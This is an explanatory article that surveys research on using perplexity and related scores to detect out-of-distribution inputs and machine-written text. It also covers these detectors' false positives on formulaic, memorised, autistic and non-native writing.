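A model built for one kind of text, such as news articles, may give poor answers when it receives another kind. Likelihood can often help detect such unfamiliar input when its style or genre is different. It works less well when only the topic is new, and repetition can make it fail completely.

### Training, scoring and choosing a threshold

To build such a detector for film reviews, a developer would take four steps:

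1. Collect film reviews and set some of them aside.
2. Train a language model on the rest, or fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on them.
3. Compute the perplexity of the reviews set aside, and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed.
4. Score each new input and flag it if its perplexity is above the threshold.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews set aside have a perplexity above 62. A threshold of 62 should then give a false positive rate of about 5%, as long as future reviews resemble these. The developer can't use the training reviews for this, because a model predicts its training texts unusually well. A threshold based on them would be too low, and the filter would flag too many normal reviews. The procedure doesn't need examples of unfamiliar text, but without them it can't estimate the detection rate.

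The main alternative to this score comes from a classifier, a model that gives a probability to each possible label, such as "positive" or "negative". The detector flags an input if even the most probable label has a low probability.

### Changes of style and changes of topic

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label. For example, book reviews and film reviews use words like "best" and "beautifully" in much the same way, but book reviews use "book" where film reviews use "movie". In a semantic shift, the features that change are the ones that determine the label, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

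Suppose that a text x consists of background features b and semantic features s, that these are independent of each other, and that b is also independent of the label y. Then

$$p(x) = p(s)\,p(b), \qquad p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(s\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)}$$

The background term is part of the likelihood but cancels out of the label probabilities, so even a perfect classifier's confidence can't be used to detect a background shift. Likelihood responds to both kinds of shift, but ordinary variation in the background can make a semantic shift hard to detect. For instance, if style and setting make the log-likelihood of normal texts vary with a standard deviation of 20 nats, and an unfamiliar topic lowers it by 10 nats, the AUROC is only about 0.64, assuming normally distributed scores. Real texts do not separate neatly into these two kinds of shift, and many inputs differ in both ways.

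### Likelihood against classifier confidence in 2021

The researchers tested this prediction with two small models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute perplexity and RoBERTa, a model of similar size, to classify texts. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Normal texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
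| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| News in the five commonest categories | News in 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia texts in four classes | Wikipedia texts in ten other classes | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Perplexity did better than confidence in 11 of the 12 main tests of background shift, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67. Confidence did better in both tests of semantic shift. Even with a respectable AUROC, a filter set to catch nearly all unfamiliar texts would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the Yelp reviews, a perplexity filter for IMDB reviews would have to flag 70% of the IMDB reviews too. To catch the same share of articles from unfamiliar news categories, a news filter would have to flag 88.5% of the normal news.

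The choice of normal text also mattered. The researchers took five genres from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, and treated each genre in turn as normal. Perplexity detected articles from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.77 when government documents were the normal text, but the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the two were swapped. Differences in entropy could explain this. If *Slate*'s prose is harder to predict, text from elsewhere will stand out less against it.

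Detecting a background shift is not always useful. A classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on SST-2 itself (93.8%), yet perplexity separated the two almost perfectly. A filter based on perplexity would have rejected reviews that the classifier could handle. A warning would have been useful when a classifier was moved from MNLI to a similar collection called RTE, because its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 76.5%, but perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.68. This was the one background test in which confidence did better than perplexity.

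The worst results came from texts designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. Most of these sets contained altered versions of MNLI sentence pairs:

| Change to the sentence pairs | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors in one word | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Second sentence repeats the first with a word changed to its opposite | 0.05 | 0.55 |

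Repetition explains the two lowest figures. One set contains the same phrase five times in a row, and in the other the second sentence is almost a copy of the first. The researchers warned that an attacker could use repetition to get past this kind of detector.

A simple classifier that used only word counts could recognise these texts after training on both normal and altered pairs, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in all four rows. Heavy overlap between the two sentences did not always lower perplexity enough to impair detection. On HANS, a set of overlapping sentence pairs that are generated from templates, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for classifier confidence.

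### Training on examples of unfamiliar text

A developer could train a detector on examples of unfamiliar text, even without knowing which unfamiliar texts will arrive later. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* by training models on an extra set of outliers from neither the normal source nor the test sources.

For text, they first trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper English, then fine-tuned them with Wikipedia text as the outliers. On normal text, the model still learned to predict the next token. On the outliers, an additional penalty pushed it to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this gives each word 9.2 nats of surprise, however easy the text would normally be to predict. In principle, this addresses the low-entropy problem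 directly, because the model learns not to predict unfamiliar text well.

The test texts came from five web sources, including emails, product reviews and blogs. The researchers used sequences of 70 words or 150 characters.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | False positive rate at 90% detection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts words | 0.81 | 0.99 | 48.5% | 1.0% |
| Predicts characters | 0.78 | 0.86 | 99.0% | 89.4% |

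The word model then detected these texts almost perfectly. The character model improved too, but would still have been useless at a threshold that catches 90% of the web texts. Part of the difference may come from formatting. For the character model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed characters that never occur in the Penn Treebank. They note that without such cleaning, a network may learn to tell the collections apart by superficial cues.

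The same method reduced but did not eliminate the failure on images. For an improved version of PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.16 to 0.76. The outliers had to be real and varied, since adding random noise to normal images did little to help the models detect other kinds of abnormal data. None of the text experiments included looping or repeated text, so they don't show whether the method would correct the error on such text.

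### Summaries, translations and distance between representations

Another way to score an input to a model that writes summaries or translations is to measure the perplexity of the model's output. When Ren and colleagues did this with a model trained on XSum, a dataset of BBC news, the scores for documents from different sources overlapped heavily, even though the documents were very different.

One of the paper's examples suggests why output perplexity can fail to flag an unfamiliar input. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is probably easy for the model to predict, so its perplexity can be low even though it is useless as a summary. Output perplexity measures how much probability the model assigns to its own output, which can be high even when the output is a poor response to an unfamiliar document.

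Ren and colleagues proposed measuring how far an input or output is from the training data inside the model. As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. The method averages the vectors from the last layer into a single vector z for the whole text. It then describes the training texts by the mean μ of their vectors and a matrix Σ that records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

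$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. A second version, the relative distance, subtracts the text's distance to a large collection of general web text.

Suppose that, in one direction, the training texts have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while web texts have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A new text at 6 has a distance of 9 from the training texts and 0.04 from the web texts, so its relative distance is 8.96 and it looks unfamiliar. A text at 1 has distances of 0.25 and 0.64, so its relative distance is −0.39 and it is closer to the training texts.

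The AUROCs for summaries, with BBC news as the normal source, were:

| Source of the documents | Perplexity of the summary | Distance of the summary | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

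The relative distance has an advantage over perplexity because it uses extra web text. The plain distance doesn't use this text but still did far better than perplexity on the news articles, so most of the improvement comes from using the representations.

In the English-to-French translation experiments, output perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5 for six of the nine test sets. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.80 or more for eight of the nine, including 0.96 for passages from the Koran and 0.97 for film subtitles, but only 0.39 for legal text. According to BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, the model translated legal text better than any other set, including held-out text from its own training source. The relative distance failed to recognise that the legal sentences came from a different source, but letting them through would not have harmed users.

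Perplexity also became a worse guide to quality on unfamiliar documents. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources, with three ratings per summary. They compared the ratings with perplexity using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The sign is reversed here, so a positive value means lower perplexity went with higher quality.

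| Source of the documents | Average human rating, out of 1 | Rank correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.70 | 0.256 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.62 | 0.186 |
| Reddit stories | 0.45 | 0.081 |
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 0.38 | 0.068 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that perplexity ranked about 63% of the pairs correctly, and 0.068 means about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 summaries, two unrelated measures would typically show a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction by chance, so the last two correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The drop from 0.256 to 0.068 is about twice its standard error, which makes the trend plausible, though the sample is small.

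The decline was milder in translation, with 1,000 sentence pairs per set. The correlation with BLEURT was 0.31 on text from the training source and fell to between 0.22 and 0.23 on medical, religious and technical text and on subtitles. It rose to 0.39 on legal text and 0.34 on noisy Reddit comments.

Perplexity and distance were useful for different purposes. Among the BBC summaries, relative distance had almost no correlation with quality (0.05), while perplexity had some. Across all four sources, the correlation with quality was 0.385 for relative distance and 0.300 for perplexity. Adding a summary's percentile ranks on the two scores raised the correlation to 0.415, probably because distance identified the sources the model handled badly and perplexity helped rank summaries within a source.

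### Larger language models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested representation distance on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They measured this distance by comparing the direction of the last token's vector with those of normal texts.

When the unfamiliar texts came from a distant domain, every model had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher. One such test treated film reviews as normal and included questions like "Who was the first American in space?" among the unfamiliar texts. Unfamiliar requests from the same domain as the normal ones were harder to detect. In a set of banking requests, for example, a question about an account balance might be unfamiliar to a system that handles only transfers. On this set, the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.89 and the largest 0.96. With a threshold that accepted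 95% of normal requests, the smallest model would also have accepted 59% of the unfamiliar ones, and the largest 20%.

These results concern distance, which Liu and colleagues did not compare with the likelihood of the input. Zhang and colleagues, who had found the extreme reversal on newsgroup posts, also tested plain likelihood on short requests and spam, using Llama 2 and Mistral, two open model families from 2023. These are the AUROCs for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters:

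| Test | Plain likelihood |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar requests, ROSTD | 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar requests, SNIPS | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar requests, CLINC150 | 0.82 |
| Spam text messages | 0.96 |
| Spam emails, SpamAssassin | 0.96 |
| Spam emails, Enron | 0.72 |
| Spam emails, Ling | 0.55 |

Plain likelihood therefore did fairly well on new kinds of request, although the earlier experiments found it weak on new topics. It detected spam text messages especially well, beating the ratio of the pretrained model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's (0.87). Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers often misspell words to avoid filters, and that many SpamAssassin emails contain technical header information. Such text is improbable as ordinary language. Spam written in normal sentences is harder to detect by likelihood, which may be why the Enron and Ling results were so much worse.

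A larger model did not help much. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 0.82 on CLINC150 and 0.53 on the Ling emails. These figures are also not a clean test of perplexity. The score was the total likelihood, so differences in message length could have raised or lowered any of them. The paper's notation also leaves it unclear whether the plain score came from the original model or the fine-tuned one, so we can't tell from the results how much fine-tuning on normal requests contributed.

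### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

If a model is trained on most of the web, its training data probably includes film reviews, banking questions and chat conversations. This makes it hard to say which inputs would be out-of-distribution for the model, and outsiders usually can't check because they don't have the data. Zhang and colleagues accept that the shift to large pretrained models means the term "out-of-distribution" should be reconsidered.

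The difficulty largely disappears if "normal" refers to a particular use instead of everything the model has read. A bank can collect requests its system is meant to answer and test whether a new request comes from the same source, regardless of whether the model saw similar requests in training. The original model's likelihood is a poor test because it reflects the whole web, where a stock phrase from a film review may be more probable than a legitimate question about a mortgage. The detector has to use the bank's collection for fine-tuning, for measuring how far a new request is from the collected ones, or at least for setting the threshold.

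A developer could instead define an unfamiliar input as one on which the system performs badly, which is closer to what most users care about. The models handled the Yelp reviews and the legal sentences as well as their usual inputs, so a good detector should have flagged these texts only under the first definition. A reported detection rate therefore means little unless the researchers say which definition they used.

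The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, which accepts almost any topic and style. Its developers could still use past requests to set a perplexity threshold, but those requests would include code, poetry and lists of names. A threshold high enough to accept all of these would also accept most unfamiliar prose.

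## Detectors of machine-written text and formulaic human writing

Detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity instead of high. The simplest version sets a threshold on the plain likelihood score. *STADEE* (2023), a paper on a later detector, credits this method to Solaiman and colleagues (2019).

### Why machine-written text is predictable

A language model that samples from its full distribution picks improbable tokens as often as their probabilities imply, so favouring probable tokens doesn't by itself make its writing more predictable than a person's. If the model had learned human writing perfectly, its output would have the same average perplexity as human writing, and a perplexity-based detector would do no better than guessing. Such a detector works only if something makes the output more predictable than samples from the full distribution.

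The sampling method can lower the perplexity of machine-written text. Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. Sampling from all four gives an average surprise of 1.21 nats, or a perplexity of 3.3. Many programs discard the less probable candidates to keep the text fluent. If only the top two remain, the average surprise under the original probabilities falls to 0.92 nats, or a perplexity of 2.5.

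Instruction tuning probably made low perplexity a stronger sign of machine-written text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT go through extra training on example answers and people's ratings, which concentrates probability on a narrower range of clear, conventional phrasings. A scoring model trained on a lot of conventional prose can easily predict the resulting text. *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023) found that many ChatGPT texts had an average perplexity of around 25, while human texts were closer to 50. AI-rephrased texts did not show the same gap.

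Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* gave users of GPTZero's first detector a rough threshold: a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not to be human. That threshold can't be applied to human texts with a perplexity near 50, because a different model scored them.

### Word ranks and burstiness

A token's rank among the model's candidates gives slightly different information from its probability. After "my favourite city is", the most probable word might have a probability of only 0.05. Its surprise is about 3 nats, which is fairly high, but it still ranks first.

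*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word by its rank among a scoring model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Graphs above the text summarise the ranks, the probabilities and the entropy of the predictions. The tool is based on the assumption that text generators mostly choose top-ranked words, so a passage with almost no red or purple is suspicious.

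Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 50 texts from each of six sources. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 at two settings and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for sports and election reports. The human-written texts came from children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. They trained simple classifiers on four sources at a time and tested them on the other two. Classifiers that used the four rank groups had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. The result for average probability had a standard deviation of 0.25, so it depended heavily on which sources were in the test. In a trial with 35 students, the display raised their accuracy from 54% to 72%.

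"Burstiness" is meant to measure variation within a text. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero computed the perplexity of each sentence with a GPT-2 model and took the standard deviation. Four sentences with perplexities of 15, 80, 25 and 40 have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 24.7. Four with perplexities of 36, 44, 38 and 42 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.2, which would count as a sign of machine-written text. Other definitions exist. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) measures variation from token to token, and some tools measure only variation in sentence length.

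### Formulaic genres

All of these scores compare machine text with some sample of human text, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that human writing has no single distribution, because it varies with genre, subject, and the writer's age, education and native language. A lawyer who has written that an agreement "shall be governed by" has few ways to finish the sentence. Abstracts tend to present a problem, a method and a result in that order, and many schools teach pupils to restate the question, give three reasons and begin the last paragraph with "In conclusion". Such text is predictable even when a person wrote it, so a detector that infers machine authorship from predictability can misclassify it.

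Patent claims are an extreme case of formulaic writing, because European law requires them to be clear and concise. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) compared 500 granted telecommunications patents with 500 generated counterparts. Three detectors that compare a text's likelihood with a baseline wrongly flagged 61% to 81% of the human claims. The average was 85% in three other technical fields, and running two of the detectors with their originally published scoring models did not solve the problem. Moving the threshold would not have helped much either. Perplexity alone reached about 61% accuracy, compared with 74% for a classifier based on seven features of linguistic complexity.

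Suppose blog posts and contracts have the following average surprise per token, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. All the numbers are invented.

| Genre | Human average | Machine average |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 3.6 nats (perplexity 36.6) | 2.8 nats (perplexity 16.4) |
| Contracts | 2.5 nats (perplexity 12.2) | 1.7 nats (perplexity 5.5) |

Within either genre the detector works well, with an AUROC of 0.97. But no single threshold suits both:

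| Flag texts below | Human blog posts flagged | Machine blog posts flagged | Human contracts flagged | Machine contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 nats | 2% | 75% | 95% | nearly all |
| 2.5 nats | almost none | 16% | 50% | nearly all |
| 1.9 nats | almost none | 0.1% | 2% | 75% |

A perplexity threshold chosen for blog posts flags almost every human-written contract, while one chosen for contracts misses almost every machine-written blog post. Measuring burstiness, the variation in perplexity between sentences, is unlikely to solve this, since contracts are also uniform from sentence to sentence.

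Setting a separate perplexity threshold for each genre can help if the user knows the genre of the text. *AI vs. Human* (2023) used a scoring model trained on scientific papers and flagged abstracts with a perplexity below 2.6 and Wikipedia-style descriptions below 4.6. The F1 scores were 94% for abstracts and 77% for descriptions. Using the 4.6 threshold for abstracts would also have flagged every abstract between 2.6 and 4.6, which the 2.6 threshold classed as human.

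A genre's score also depends on the scoring model. In 2019, Gehrmann and colleagues displayed a scientific abstract with many words in red and purple, the colors for words that a small GPT-2 model had ranked as unlikely. By that measure, the abstract looked clearly human. A model trained on little technical text gives technical vocabulary low probability, whereas a model trained on more text from the field may give the same words high probability.

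### Memorised texts and the US Constitution

Human writing can also have low perplexity because the scoring model has memorised it. If a model gives every token of a famous passage a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11, however original the passage was when written. Searching for existing copies of the text can correct this, but using a genre-specific threshold can't.

*Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (Ars Technica, 2023) reported the best-known case. In a screenshot that went viral in April 2023, GPTZero labeled part of the Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". ZeroGPT, a separate product, also classed part of the Constitution as AI-written. The article described OpenAI's Text Classifier as unreliable too.

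Pangram, which sells a rival detector, gives the same explanation for similar verdicts on the Declaration of Independence, the Bible and *Frankenstein*. The Declaration appears thousands of times in training data, so language models assign a high probability to each of its words. This fits the low perplexities that Mudireddy and colleagues found for *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. But the Constitution is also formal legal prose, and the screenshots can't show how much its genre contributed to the verdict. A fairer test would compare it with obscure legal documents from the same period.

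### Autistic writers on Reddit

Some autistic people report that teachers or colleagues have wrongly accused them of using AI, and suspect their writing style is why. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on 59,947 Reddit posts, comparing posts from 13 forums for autistic people with similar personal posts from 12 general forums. They used only one post per author and, as far as they could, removed autistic writers from the general group.

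Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on the first 300 words of longer posts.

| Sample | Posts | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posts | 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| First 300 words | 33,216 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratios come from a regression that controlled for perplexity, burstiness, word length, sentence length, date and, in the first sample, post length. Both ratios were statistically significant, although the first difference amounts to only four extra flags per 1,000 posts.

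Average perplexity and burstiness were almost equal in the two groups, and slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so the data don't support the idea that the gap in AI scores arose because autistic people write more predictably. The detector was a classifier that OpenAI had trained in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output, not a perplexity test. Among full posts, lower perplexity was associated with a higher AI score, but the gap between the groups remained after the regression accounted for this. In the 300-word sample, perplexity had no significant effect.

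The cause is therefore unknown. It could be another feature of style or a difference in topic, which Chambers and Kelley did not match closely. They also couldn't verify who was autistic. Some posts date from as late as 2024, so a few may really be machine-written. Assigning people to the wrong group would tend to hide a real difference, and Chambers and Kelley suspect the true gap is larger.

### How current detectors work

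The leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers. They learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing, so they can use any feature that separates the two. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a method that deals directly with formulaic writing:

1. Train a classifier on human and machine-written texts.
2. Run it on a large collection of human texts and find the ones it wrongly flags.
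3. Have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of each, a text on the same subject and of similar length.
4. Add both versions to the training data and train again.

If a classifier has been flagging reviews for their stock phrases, training it on human and machine reviews that share those phrases forces it to learn another difference. A perplexity threshold can't learn in this way.

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, trained on millions of documents to label texts as human, AI or mixed. Independent testers still sometimes call GPTZero a perplexity detector, as the research group Epoch AI did in 2026, but the company's own documents contradict this. GPTZero's exact architecture is secret. Trained classifiers may also detect predictability indirectly, since stock phrases are both predictable and common in machine writing.

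The same report compares GPTZero with older detectors on text from late-2025 models. Binoculars, one of the detectors in the patent study, had an AUROC of 0.84 on essays but 0.40 on scientific abstracts, where it usually ranked human texts as more machine-like than generated ones. GPTZero scored 0.999 on both. GPTZero's maker ran the test itself, and it attributes the older detectors' weaker results to their outdated scoring models.

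General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to say whether a human or an AI had written a text and to quote their evidence. Among 9,687 English human documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI-written and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Each detected 97% of fully machine-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

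### False positives by genre

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. These are the shares each one wrongly flagged:

| Genre | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% |
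| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.50% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |

Short reviews had the highest error rates overall, while highly formulaic résumés had almost no errors, so length may affect these detectors more than formula does. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested the detectors on, which makes the results look better. But with a single threshold of 0.5, the overall error rates were still low, at 0% for Pangram, 0.1% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero.

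In the same study, an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages at that threshold, while the similar classifier in the Reddit study flagged under 2%. Genre alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so neither figure is a safe estimate of this type of detector's error rate.

Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022 and split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, or about 10% of the fiction passages. Even if the passages were independent, zero errors in 495 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. In a larger test, reported in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000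 human-written abstracts.

False positive rates rise under less favourable conditions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but the false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" as an accusation. For GPTZero, it rose about tenfold when they also accepted low-confidence verdicts. Pangram's developer calls poetry a challenging genre and reports slightly more false positives on human text passed through Google Translate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that an open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

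In scientific writing, trained detectors now fail mainly by missing machine text. The study of 5,000 abstracts also tested abstracts rewritten by language models, and Pangram labelled 27% to 45% of them as fully human, depending on the field. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate particular scientists, Pangram missed 25% of the passages and GPTZero 24%, compared with 1% and 2% for imitations of fiction writers. None of these tests gives a separate false positive rate for contracts or patent claims, so they don't show whether trained detectors avoid the errors that Banerjee found.

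## Non-native writing and the direction of the error

People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their texts easier for a language model to predict. But they also tend to make more spelling and grammar mistakes, which makes their texts harder to predict. A detector that flags low perplexity will flag their texts more often than those of native speakers if the first effect is larger, and less often if the second is.

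### Vocabulary against errors

Suppose a native speaker writes a 20-token sentence with a total surprise of 60 nats. A learner makes the same point with common words in place of three rarer ones. Each substitution lowers the total by 4 nats, and each mistake raises it by 5. These values are invented, and both sentences have the same number of tokens for simplicity.

| Version of the sentence | Total surprise in nats | Average per token | Perplexity |
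|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary, no mistakes | 60 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| Plain vocabulary, no mistakes | 48 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| Plain vocabulary, one mistake | 53 | 2.65 | 14.2 |
| Plain vocabulary, three mistakes | 63 | 3.15 | 23.3 |

With one mistake, the learner's sentence is still easier to predict than the native speaker's. With three, it is harder.

A misspelt word can produce several low-probability tokens, because tokenisers split many words into pieces. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) examined how Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, scored individual tokens in learners' Czech. The first token of a correct word was often hard to predict but the rest were usually easy, whereas in a misspelt word the later tokens had low probability too.

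The balance between the two effects depends on the language, how formulaic the genre is, and the writer's proficiency. Czech words change their endings far more than English words do, so learners of Czech have more chances to make mistakes. Advanced learners make fewer mistakes and know more words. If an editor corrects a text before anyone scores it, the mistakes disappear but the vocabulary may stay plain.

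### The TOEFL essays of 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The TOEFL is an English test for university applicants.

On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words lower an essay's perplexity, while fancier words make detectors more likely to classify it as human-written.

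To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite both sets of essays. It made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's and simplified the words in the American essays.

| Essays | Flagged as written | Change made by ChatGPT | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61% | Richer word choices | 12% |
| US eighth grade | 5% | Simpler word choices | 57% |

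Perplexity rose in the first set and fell in the second, as the explanation predicts. After the change, ChatGPT had written part of every essay, so a flag was no longer clearly a mistake. Yet the TOEFL essays received only about a fifth as many flags as before. The test doesn't completely isolate vocabulary, since ChatGPT may also have corrected the grammar. But correcting grammar should lower perplexity, so it can't explain the rise in the TOEFL essays.

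The researchers also found weaker evidence of the same effect among scientists. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (P = 0.035), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings. With so many papers, that P-value suggests the difference is small, and an author's country is only a rough guide to their native language.

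The sample was small, but chance can't explain the result. With 91 essays, a false positive rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the gap between the groups was 56 points. The choice of essays is a more serious problem, because the two groups differed in age, country and task as well as native language, and essays from a forum may not be typical of what TOEFL candidates write. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

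The task alone could account for part of the gap. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had four models write Russian texts for 45 tasks, with several versions of the instructions for each, and scored the texts in four ways. Changing only the instructions shifted all four scores, three in one direction and one in the other. Scores can therefore change while the author stays the same, but because models wrote all the texts in this comparison, it can't show how much the TOEFL format affects people's writing.

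Text length could matter too. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, responded that its tool had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley.

### The opposite result in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison with 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 of similar length by native speakers in primary and secondary schools. Russian was the learners' most common native language, followed by Chinese. To make the scores more stable, the researchers left out the first 50 tokens of each essay.

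The learners' essays had an average surprise of 3.48 nats per token (a perplexity of about 32), and the native pupils' essays averaged 3.19 nats (a perplexity of about 24). If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random learner's essay would be harder to predict than a random native pupil's about 65% of the time. The TOEFL essays averaged 2.50 nats and the American essays 2.99, so under the same assumption the non-native essay would be easier to predict about 80% of the time. The same model scored both comparisons, so a difference in models can't explain the change in direction.

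Al Ali and colleagues also compared 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. The learners' essays averaged 2.97 nats and the native speakers' averaged 2.85, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few essays, this doesn't show that the two groups write equally predictable Czech.

Age seems to matter at least as much as native language. The older native pupils' essays averaged 0.34 nats less than those of the general group of native pupils, a larger gap than the 0.29 nats between learners and natives. The older pupils' essays were also longer, which may explain some of this gap. The American eighth-graders' essays may therefore have been hard to predict partly because the pupils were young.

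Genre had a much larger effect than either. A set of 1,655 thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged only 2.34 nats. That is close to the 2.14 nats of texts that GPT-4o wrote in imitation of Czech news, non-fiction and fiction. The human texts it imitated averaged 3.30 nats. If the scores follow bell curves, a perplexity threshold halfway between the last two averages, at 2.72 nats, would catch about 98% of the GPT-4o texts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human texts they imitated. The third column of the table gives the share of other human texts that this hypothetical threshold would flag, and the last three give the measured false positive rates of real detectors.

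| Human texts | Average surprise in nats | Perplexity threshold | Word-based classifier | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners | 3.48 | 9% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Essays by native pupils | 3.19 | 17% | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Essays by advanced learners | 2.97 | 24% | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0% |
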